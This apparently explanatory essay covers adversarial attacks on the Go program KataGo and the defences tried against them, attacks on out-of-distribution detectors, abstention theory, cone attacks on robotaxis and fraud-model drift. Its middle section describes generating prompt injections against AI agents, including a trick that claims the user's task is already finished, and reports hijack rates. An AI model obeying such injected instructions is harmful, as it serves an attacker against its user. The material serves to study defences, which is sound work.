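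Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started with random play and practised against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Its first opponents were early, weak versions, followed by stronger ones and finally the strongest version with more and more search. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use the network's parameters.

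The researchers' first successful adversary depended on the scoring rules. It led KataGo to pass when the adversary was ahead under the computer rules KataGo used, although a human would have seen KataGo as the winner. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

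Repeating the attack against the patched program exposed a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo using 4,096 search visits per move.

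The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before. This is good evidence for the two-problem view, because years of ordinary use, much of it by strong players, had not revealed an error that a deliberate search could find.

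### Three defences against the cyclic attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. This soon worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games against the same network when the network used 4,096 visits.

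*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence after a longer run, along with two others. By December 2023 KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training, and the original adversary never beat it. Further training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. The revised attack differed only slightly from the old one. At 4,096 visits, a cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network.

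Another adversary exploited a new weakness in that network, winning 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The developer added examples of this "gift" attack and of newer cyclic attacks to the training data in February 2024. Another cyclic adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

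The second defence imitated an arms race over nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned each time to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions, won 81% of games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program.

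For the third defence, the researchers trained a vision transformer to replace KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network represents the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, which then fails for large rings. They chose a transformer because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the transformer reached the level of top human players. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

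| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
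| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separate new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

### Search, scoring rules and cost

More search helps the defender in Go, but the table shows that the benefit varies widely. For the 2022 version, about 2,400 times as much search reduced the original adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%, a figure based on only 50 games. A search of that size takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. For the version that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training, eight times as much search cut the separate adversary's win rate from 81% to 4%. This is the best result for the defenders, and it suggests that adversarial training and search work better together. The final adversary of the series, which had more training, still won 42% of games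 when the defender used 16 times as much search as that.

The complaint about scoring rules is fair for the passing attack, since KataGo lost those games partly because the computer rules count territory differently from how people do. The complaint does not apply to the cyclic attack, in which KataGo loses a large group of stones on the board. Wang and colleagues checked that their cyclic adversary was not winning through the passing attack.

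A third objection is that the attacks required a lot of computing. The original cyclic adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days (about six years) on one graphics processor, spread over many machines. That was about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and more than most people who play against a Go program could afford. But only the first attacker needs that much compute. Once the method was discovered, a human expert could use it without a computer, and other players repeated it against several other programs.

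Defenders needed little compute to train against an attack they already knew, but in the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully, and they suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks. The newest KataGo network in their study dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how well later versions resist attack.

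Evidence from Go also gives the one-problem view some support. Nearly all the reliable attacks were variations on a ring of stones, and people find every variation about equally easy to handle. This is what we would expect if the programs had learned the wrong concept of a safe group and learning the right one would defeat all the variations. Wang and colleagues found a few parts of KataGo's network that responded differently when changing a single stone broke a ring, and training against the attack changed the same parts. But the training did not teach KataGo the right concept. Each time it learned to avoid particular rings, further search found others that worked.

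### Training agents on more prompt injections

Developers of AI agents use a similar defence against prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent serve someone other than its user. They generate injections with automated tools, then train the agent to ignore the ones that work. One might expect a tool that finds more successful attacks to produce a safer agent.

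*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with two existing tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacked two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained fresh copies of each model on each collection, using either imitation of recorded good behaviour or reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection.

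He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 tasks from a different set, using three kinds of attack that were absent from training. They chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). Two of the three attacks rewrote their injections after seeing how the agent responded, with around 250 attempts per task. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. Its last column is for a third tool, which the researchers designed themselves.

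| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

In three of the four rows, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Both agents were trained, so this doesn't show that training was worse than no training. Two of the three differences are only one or two tasks, and even the gap between 11 and 19 could be partly due to chance in a test of 40. The safest conclusion is that finding many more successful attacks did not reliably produce a stronger defence.

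Given the last column, a large collection is unlikely to be harmful in itself. PIPETTE collected more injections than either of the other tools, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B, and gave the best protection in every row. According to He and colleagues, the difference is variety. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by repeating the trick than by looking for another. The existing tools' measures to encourage variety compare wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick.

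PIPETTE uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works, breaks the descriptions down into a small set of recurring strategies, and gives the attack tool an extra reward for a success that those strategies do not explain. The researchers compared the tools by scoring, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies in each tool's collection of injections accounted for a separate family of injections. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. The collections also differed in size and sampling method, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

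The complete system also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, five kinds of prewritten injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. Attacks that adapted to the agent's responses succeeded more often. On the 40 difficult tasks, the stronger adaptive attack succeeded 2.5% of the time against Llama-8B, 5% against a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Without the new training, the rates were 17.5%, 70% and 92.5%. The smallest of these three models was the hardest to hijack before training, but the models come from different developers, so this comparison cannot establish a trend with size.

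The training protected the agents without making them refuse work. On tasks with no attack, Qwen3-4B completed 62% before training and 65% after, and the other models stayed close to their original rates. These rates matter because an agent can avoid every injection by stopping whenever it reads something suspicious, but an attacker could then use suspicious text to put it out of service.

These results are much better than any the Go defences achieved, but the agents faced a weaker test. The adaptive attacks used a language model with only 4 billion parameters to write the injections, and nobody had tailored its instructions to PIPETTE. The Go defences looked just as successful against the adversaries they had trained on, but failed when researchers trained new ones against the finished program. A comparable test for PIPETTE would train a stronger attack model directly against the hardened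 agent and see whether the 10% rises.

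## Whether a system can recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to act

Training against attacks made Go programs and AI agents harder to beat, but some attacks kept working. Restricting a system to familiar conditions could still protect it if the system recognised unfamiliar inputs and declined to act on them. The argument against restriction assumes that no system can recognise such inputs reliably. Researchers have tested this assumption by attacking detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and theorists have worked out how well a system can perform against an adversary when it is allowed to abstain.

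### How detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution detector calculates a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Many detectors are added to a trained classifier and use numbers it already produces. The simplest uses the classifier's highest class probability as the score. Suppose an animal classifier is shown a photograph of a cat and gives probabilities of 0.97 for cat, 0.02 for dog and 0.01 for horse, but for a photograph of a lorry it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.70, the system would answer "cat" for the cat and abstain on the lorry. Other detectors use entropy, −Σ*p* ln *p*, which is higher when the probabilities are more even. It is 0.15 for the cat and 1.08 for the lorry, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities.

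Some detectors compare the classifier's internal representation of an image with its representations of the training images, instead of using its output probabilities. One version measures the distance to the nearest training images. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance to a class average and gives more weight to differences in features that vary little among the training images.

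Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. Like accuracy, AUROC is an average over random inputs.

Attackers can also target the score itself. An attacker with access to the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score, change the image slightly in the most useful direction, and repeat. If *g*(*x*) measures how strange an image is and *τ* is the threshold, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *g*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *τ*. In the example, the attacker only has to raise any one of the lorry's three probabilities to 0.70. The opposite attack pushes a familiar image above the threshold, so the system refuses an input it would have handled correctly.

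### Detectors under attack

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 add-on detectors on images altered to fool the underlying classifier. In one test, a standard attack that alters images in repeated small steps fooled a common ImageNet network 99.97% of the time. Twelve of the detectors had an AUROC below 6%, meaning they nearly always rated the altered images as more familiar than ordinary photographs. This is probably because the attack pushes the classifier towards a very confident wrong answer, and many of these detectors treat confidence as a sign of familiarity.

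Two detectors based on Mahalanobis distance did far better, with AUROCs of 99.95% and 95%. But the better one fell to 49%, no better than chance, against a different attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

The test was harsh because most of these detectors were meant to flag new kinds of object, and an altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. It was also lenient because the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, not to lower the detector's score.

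Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, did attack the score. They trained classifiers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and took the unfamiliar images from six other datasets. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The table gives the average AUROC (%) over the six datasets for four training methods.

| Training | No attack | Familiar images made to look strange | Strange images made to look familiar | Both attacks |
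|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with some example outliers | 97 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Against attacks on the outliers (ATOM) | 97 | 9 | 65 | 1 |
| Against attacks on the classifier (TRADES) | 72 | 58 | 60 | 46 |
| Against attacks on both (HALO) | 91 | 78 | 80 | 62 |

Training a classifier against attacks gives its detector some protection, but not enough. When the attacker could alter both familiar and unfamiliar images, the detector did slightly worse than chance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the gap with a small artificial example in which a perfect classifier and detector are possible. Training against attacks on the familiar classes made the classifier robust, but altered outliers still got past the detector. Training against attacks on the outliers left the familiar classes vulnerable, and only training against both kinds of attack removed both weaknesses.

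HALO applies that approach to photographs and outperforms the earlier methods in most tests. But an AUROC of 62% under both attacks is too low to rely on in banking or driving, and that was against an attacker limited to changes that people would barely notice.

### Rejecting inputs in batches

Detectors like these judge each input separately, so an attacker who finds one error that the detector accepts can keep repeating it. Judging inputs together can expose the repetition, since 400 copies of an odd payment are suspicious even if a single copy isn't. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. They call the task PQ learning, after the training distribution *P* and the test distribution *Q*, which can differ completely.

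As an illustration, suppose that a payment is fraudulent if its amount lies in one narrow band, which the bank doesn't know, and that all the bank's training payments are legitimate. The method then works as follows:

1. The bank trains a classifier *h* on the labelled payments. Here *h* calls every payment legitimate, which fits the records perfectly.
2. An adversary who knows the training data, the true rule, *h* and the rest of the method replaces any number of payments in a new batch. Suppose the batch has 10,000 payments, and the adversary puts 400 of them between €412 and €413, where the records have none.
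3. The bank looks for a rival classifier that agrees with *h* on all the training payments but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible. A rival that places the fraudulent band between €412 and €413 disagrees with *h* on 400 payments, or 4% of the batch.
4. If the disagreement is larger than a chosen limit *ε*, say 1%, the bank rejects every payment on which the two classifiers disagree. It then looks for another rival among the remaining payments.
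5. When no rival disagrees with *h* on more than *ε* of the batch, the bank stops and uses *h* for everything it hasn't rejected.

In step 3, the algorithm picks the rival with the highest score, which is the share of the batch it disagrees on minus *n* + 1 times the share of the *n* training examples it disagrees on. Disagreeing on even one training example lowers the score by (*n* + 1)/*n*, more than a rival could gain by disagreeing on the whole batch. Each round of rejection removes more than *ε* of the batch, so there are at most 1/*ε* rounds, or 100 in this example.

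When the algorithm stops, the accepted payments that *h* gets wrong make up at most a fraction *ε* of the batch. The true rule is one of the possible rivals, because it agrees with *h* on all the training data. If *h* made more errors than this on the accepted payments, the true rule would disagree with it on every one of those errors, and the algorithm would not have stopped. This holds however the adversary chose the batch.

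The method also rejects few ordinary payments. It never rejects a training example, and ordinary payments come from the same distribution as the training examples. If a region contains no training examples and a few simple classifiers can describe it, then with enough training data it is very unlikely to contain many ordinary payments.

### Why the method needs a batch

Without the batch, the bank could not tell which gap between neighbouring amounts in its records contained the fraudulent band. If it accepted payments in every gap, the adversary could send all the frauds through the one containing the band. If it rejected payments in every gap, it would refuse nearly every honest payment with a new amount. With the batch, the bank can see which gaps contain suspiciously many payments and accept payments in the others, with a few errors.

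The payments in the batch need no labels, which helps a bank that learns about fraud only weeks later. But the bank has to wait for the batch to fill. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a service needing immediate decisions could still run the method daily and review the inputs it rejects. For instant payments, a nightly check would come too late for that day's frauds but could stop the same trick the next day.

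Two experiments tested a simple version of the method on handwritten letters. In the first, an adversary found letters that the classifier misread and repeated them many times. In the second, the classifier had learned only lower-case letters, and the test set also contained capitals. In both experiments, the method was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

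### The price of arbitrary inputs

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the share of the batch that the method accepts and gets wrong is at most *ε*\*, and so is the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects, where

*ε*\* = √((2*d*/*n*) log₂ 2*n*) + (1/*n*) log₂(1/*δ*).

*n* is the number of training examples, which is also the batch size, and *d* is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is of order √(*d*/*n*), compared with the usual *d*/*n* when the test data come from the training distribution.

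For a million training examples and *d* = 100, √(*d*/*n*) is 1% and *d*/*n* is 0.01%, so allowing arbitrary inputs makes the limit 100 times larger. The full formula, with its constants and logarithm, gives about 6.5%. Bringing that down to 1% would take about 53 million labelled examples and a batch of the same size.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families of classifiers, no algorithm can do better than a constant times √(*d*/*n*), even with unlimited unlabelled test data. The batch must also be large. With *d* = 100 and a batch of 1,000 payments, the corresponding rate is about 32%, however many training records the bank has.

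The guarantee limits rejections of inputs from the training distribution *P*. No method can guarantee a low rejection rate on an arbitrary distribution *Q*, since sometimes it should reject nearly all inputs. The rejection rate on *Q* is at most the rate on *P* plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn one into the other. If the rate on *P* is at most 6.5% and attackers replace 5% of payments, the rejection rate is at most 11.5%. If *P* and *Q* have no inputs in common, the distance is 100% and the bound allows every input to be rejected. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect honest shopping agents from rejection if their payments resemble nothing in the records.

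The results also depend on the true rule staying the same and belonging to the family of classifiers. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share *η* of inputs, the combined rate of errors and rejections can't be guaranteed to fall below the order of √*η*. If a bank's best available rule misjudges 1% of payments, that is roughly 10%.

### Deciding on each input as it arrives

Goel and colleagues studied systems that must respond to each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch. In each round of their model, the adversary either lets through a clean input, drawn at random from the ordinary distribution, or injects any input it chooses. The system answers or abstains without knowing which kind it received, and then learns the true label. Every wrong answer counts against the system, but an abstention does so only if the input was clean.

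*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best result for a system that knows the clean distribution. Its method is easiest to follow in the payment-threshold game, where an adversary who keeps presenting midpoints can cause endless mistakes unless the system is allowed to abstain.

Let *p* be the probability that a clean payment falls in the range where the threshold could still lie. The system tracks its uncertainty with the quantity

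Θ = 1 + *βp*,

where *β* is a large number that the designer chooses. For each payment, it calculates what Θ would become if the payment turned out to be fraudulent, and what it would become if the payment turned out to be legitimate. If both values are above three quarters of the current Θ, the system abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer that has the larger value. A wrong answer therefore reduces Θ by at least a quarter.

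Since Θ starts at no more than 1 + *β* and cannot fall below 1, the system makes at most 48 mistakes when *β* is a million. An adversary who halves *p* each time causes only 20 mistakes. By then, fewer than one clean payment in a million falls in the remaining range, and the system abstains on every further midpoint, which honest customers would hardly ever notice.

For other families of rules, the measure of uncertainty is Θ = Σ *β*ᵏ*ρ*ₖ, where *ρ*ₖ is the probability that the remaining rules can label *k* random clean inputs in every possible combination. Over *T* rounds, Blanchard and colleagues prove that

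mistakes ≤ *d* ln(1 + *β*) / ln(4/3), and expected wrongful abstentions ≤ 2*T*/*β*.

With *d* = 10, a million rounds and *β* also a million, the system makes at most about 480 mistakes and wrongly abstains about twice on average. These figures hold however many inputs the adversary injects, even if it adapts to everything the system has done. The original method of Goel and colleagues had a mistake bound of order *d*² log *T*, which the new method reduces by a factor of *d*.

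### When the clean distribution is unknown

A bank doesn't know the exact distribution of honest payments, because its records mix honest and hostile ones. An adversary can also distort the bank's estimate of that distribution. For example, injecting many copies of a payment the system has already learned makes the estimate look more certain, although the copies add no information about honest payments.

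Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every family with a finite VC dimension *d* when the clean distribution is unknown. It applies to a non-adaptive adversary, who chooses all the injected inputs in advance. At its most balanced setting, the limits on mistakes and wrongful abstentions both grow roughly as *T*^(3/4), where *T* is the number of rounds, but the limit on abstentions has an extra factor of *d*². For *d* = 10 and a million rounds, that limit is larger than the number of rounds, so it doesn't restrict how often the system can wrongly abstain.

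By November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues had reduced both quantities to the order of √(*dT*), or about 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. With the constants included, the theorem allows about 21,500 mistakes, or 2% of the rounds.

A designer can reduce mistakes by accepting more wrongful abstentions, or the reverse. For any *α* from 0 up to 1, the method makes on the order of *T*^*α* mistakes and *dT*^(1−*α*) wrongful abstentions. Setting *α* to one third would mean roughly 100 mistakes and 100,000 wrongful abstentions, ignoring constant factors.

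No method can escape this trade-off for every family. In the proof, the adversary prepares many blocks of inputs that look alike, and only one block is clean. Each block contains inputs whose labels the system can only guess. If the system answers, it makes mistakes in every block. If it abstains, some of its abstentions fall in the clean block, which it can't identify. But the proven minimum is far below the error counts for known methods. In the example with *d* = 10, it is only about three errors of both kinds combined. The theory is much more informative about how errors grow than about how many to expect.

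Adaptive adversaries remain difficult to handle when the clean distribution is unknown. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every family with a finite VC dimension allows good guarantees against such adversaries, and later results require extra structure. Linear classifiers have that structure. But with ten features, the limit on their mistakes includes a term of about 5 × 10¹⁰ before constants, so a million rounds is far too few for the limit to be informative.

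### What the guarantees assume

Most of these results require a fixed true labelling that belongs to a known family of rules. Fraud does not fit this well, because the same payment may be legitimate from one customer and fraudulent from another. A richer family would fit better but would raise *d*. If *d* were a million, the limit of 480 mistakes would become 48 million, which is useless over a million rounds.

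Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops the assumption of a fixed labelling and lets the adversary choose every label, even adaptively. The method uses pairs of rules that bound the possible answers from below and above, answering where the two rules agree and abstaining where they differ. For suitable families of rules, wrongful abstentions and mistakes beyond those of the best single rule can both grow as *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, or about 10,000 in a million rounds, ignoring other factors. Because the comparison is with the best fixed rule in the family, the system may do badly if fraudsters change their methods so much that every fixed rule does badly.

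The system must also receive the correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues describe a version in which the system never sees the label after abstaining, with similar guarantees against a non-adaptive adversary. This suits cases where nobody follows up on an input after the system abstains. It still assumes that the correct label arrives soon after every answer, whereas a bank's labels arrive late.

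### Forcing a system to stop

In all the sequential results, abstaining on an injected input carries no penalty. Yu and Blanchard consider this essentially necessary when an adversary may control a large part of the data. In the threshold game, the adversary can keep sending midpoints after the system has stopped answering them. If each abstention takes €2 of a reviewer's time, abstaining on 100,000 payments costs the bank €200,000, and honest customers wait longer for a decision. Limiting the number of abstentions would not solve the problem, because the system would have to guess once it reached the limit.

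Abstaining sometimes does little harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If it declines to guess, it waits until it knows which instructions are needed, as a simpler processor always would. An attacker who makes it abstain removes the speed advantage but does no further harm.

Goel and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should hand control to its driver when it meets weather or signs outside its training. A driverless taxi can't do this, so it may have to stop in the road and block other people.

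In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED reported that a car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone, and that the group was responsible for dozens of such incidents over a few months. Fortune (2023) reported that the group promoted a "Week of Cone" shortly before a state hearing on letting both companies carry passengers around the clock. The activists complained that the taxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, and their protest exploited the same tendency to stop.

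Mission Local reported that the cars treated cones as a sure sign of an emergency. If so, the cars' recognition was working, and a more accurate detector would not have helped, because the activists wanted to trigger the cautious response. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did the digital equivalent by altering familiar images until a detector rejected them.

A similar case began in Denver in September 2026, when Waymo started its service there. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who stops the taxis by pulling in front of them, surrounds them with cones and throws eggs at them. Police attribute about 30 incidents to him (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a Waymo competitor, but his motive is unknown. The district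 attorney's office declined to press charges because it found no damage. This kind of attack requires no knowledge of machine learning and has so far carried little legal risk.

Waymo could make its cars stop less readily, but that has its own dangers. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company recalled its taxis in November 2026 over problems with closed motorway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. A narrower rule, under which a car ignores a cone on its own bonnet, might have defeated the San Francisco protest, since road crews have no reason to put one there. It would not have helped in Denver, where the cones stood around the cars, much as they might at real roadworks.

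## How real attackers, fraudsters and competitors choose inputs

The man who surrounds Waymo's taxis with cones in Denver needs to know only that they stop for cones. In most of the theory, the adversary knows the model and the defence, controls the model's inputs exactly and can search for as long as it likes. If real opponents are much weaker than this, a system that fails worst-case tests might still be safe in practice. But even a weak opponent can do a lot of damage if the system's errors are easy to find.

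### How quickly fraud models lose accuracy

A payment-fraud model can deteriorate within weeks. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes monthly results for a production model in online retail, with the threshold set each month so that the model caught 80% of fraud. The model scored 61.27% in April and 19.27% in May. The score appears to be precision, which would mean about six in ten alarms were real fraud in April and fewer than two in ten in May. Fraudsters may have changed tactics, but the score could also have dropped because fraud became rarer or customers started to shop differently.

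Attackers' changes are easier to see in malware, because analysts sort it into families. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a detector on three months of samples and tested it on each later month. Families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware. The detector caught between 70% and 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of known families. With monthly retraining, it caught 99.5% of all malware in the last two months, compared with 96.2% without retraining. Attackers wrote the new families, but these figures don't show whether they were responding to this detector.

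The coordinated run of low-value payments at Coinbase shows how little retraining may help against a sudden attack. Tan and colleagues found that the periodically retrained model caught about 19 more of those 206 frauds than the model that was never retrained (9.2 percentage points). A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history caught about 79 more (38.4 points), without having seen an example of the attack. But on a separate group of 55 high-value frauds, the language model caught about nine fewer than the model that was never retrained. The full system, which also learned rules from past mistakes, did better than both on each group.

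*SHERLOCK* (2025), a risk system for online retail, starts retraining whenever the seven-day average of its main quality score falls 5% below the level it reached after the previous update. During 90 days of observation, the score took about a week to recover after retraining began, settling at 86% after the first cycle and 87% after the second. A team that retrains at this pace can keep up with gradual change, but a burst lasting a few days may be over before the retrained model is ready.

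### Separating fraudsters from ordinary customers

To tell whether fraudsters are making a model less accurate, analysts first need to know how much customers' habits change anyway. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied payments made in shops with Belgian cards over 92 days in 2015. For each pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day and tested whether it could tell which day other payments came from. If it could, people had shopped differently on the two days.

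The differences between days matched the calendar almost exactly, with four groups: working days, Saturdays (with most Fridays), Sundays and school holidays. Ascension Day and Whit Monday, when shops were closed, grouped with the Sundays. Nearly all card payments are legitimate, so these differences mostly reflected customers' behaviour. Giving a fraud model the type of day as an input raised its average precision-recall score only slightly, from 0.199 to 0.204, and lowered the score in two of the five test weeks.

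Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested more directly whether fraud itself had changed. He divided a set of online transactions into a training period and four later windows, then trained a classifier to predict which period a transaction came from. It was right about 68% to 70% of the time, so the transactions had changed. He then added whether each transaction was fraudulent to the classifier's inputs. This should have helped if the same kind of payment had become more or less likely to be fraud, but it made no detectable difference. A fraud classifier trained on the early period also did no worse on the later windows.

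An anomaly detector looks for unusual payments without learning from fraud labels, but its precision-recall score still fell by 46% between the first and last windows. The share of payments that were fraudulent fell by only 13%, so rarer fraud probably explains only part of the decline. Ordinary change can therefore make a detector much worse even if fraudsters keep doing the same things.

However, the first test could have missed a change in fraud, because frauds made up only about 4% of transactions. Even if every fraud had changed completely, knowing the labels could have improved the guesses about dates by little more than one percentage point. The fraud classifier's steady performance is better evidence that the old patterns still worked.

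Companies often begin with a simpler alarm. Fantes (2026), in *Something Went Bump in the Data*, describes how the fraud-detection company SentiLink compares the scores its models give each week with those from an earlier period. It uses the population stability index, which analysts calculate by dividing the scores into ranges and adding up

(*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is the old share of applications in a range and *q* is the new share. SentiLink treats a result below 0.1 as normal and one above 0.2 as a warning. Suppose the share of applications with very high scores falls from 12% to 4%, while the share with middling scores rises from 10% to 18%. The index is then about 0.13, which calls for a closer look.

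In October 2025, many applications to one of SentiLink's customers scored between 500 and 600 when they would once have scored above 700, the high-risk range. Analysts found that an unusual number of applications combined a brand-new email address with an old phone number. One such application is unremarkable because people do open new email accounts, but thousands together pointed to a bot attack, since attackers can create email addresses in bulk and buy old phone numbers from lists.

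Three months earlier, a different customer had set off the same alarm for an innocent reason. It had changed its application form, and nearly everyone now gave an email address, whereas more than half had previously left it out. The index can also be calculated for an input instead of a score. If the share of missing addresses fell from 55% to 3%, the index would be about 1.9, many times the value in the invented attack above. The size of a shift is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone intended it. SentiLink's analysts found the cause by checking which inputs had changed and talking to the customer.

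### Staying just below the threshold

Fraudsters can learn from a system without knowing how it works. According to *FraudFox*, a paper from Amazon, they "poke" around for weaknesses, and fraudulent orders tend to collect just below the boundary at which the company would investigate. That boundary depends on an order's price as well as its fraud score. If the company wants to maximise its expected profit, it should approve an order when the probability of fraud is below

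(*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

Here *v* is the price, *m* is the profit margin, *d* is the share of the price lost to an undetected fraud, *c* is the cost of an investigation and *f* is the cost of annoying an honest customer.

Suppose a company's margin is 10%, it loses 90% of the price on an undetected fraud, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $20. The company should then approve a $500 order if the chance of fraud is below about 14%, but a $50 order if it is below about 43%. This rule is sensible for each order separately, but a fraudster who discovers it can get many suspicious orders approved by keeping each one small.

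FraudFox responds by learning most from confirmed frauds near the boundary. It weights each fraud by *β*e^(−*αD*), where *D* is its distance from the boundary and the company chooses *α* and *β*. With *α* = 10, a fraud at a distance of 0.01 has about 18 times the weight of one at 0.3.

A good model would produce some clustering of fraud below the boundary even if fraudsters never probed it or adapted, because the approved orders with the highest scores are the most likely to be fraudulent. A company could check whether fraudsters are adapting by moving the boundary. If the cluster moves with it over the following weeks, they are probably learning where it is.

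People can also open several accounts, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, and divide their activity so that no single account looks suspicious. Stripe, a payments company, reports that some offenders spread stolen-card activity over several accounts to avoid detection for longer. It links more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies on its network to people who open multiple accounts, whether for this purpose or to reuse promotions. Free trials are a common target because AI companies give new users access to expensive computing. *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse* (Lin and Wang) reports that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. Some of that increase could reflect better detection or more trials, and Stripe sells the detection product.

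### Visible distortions on social media

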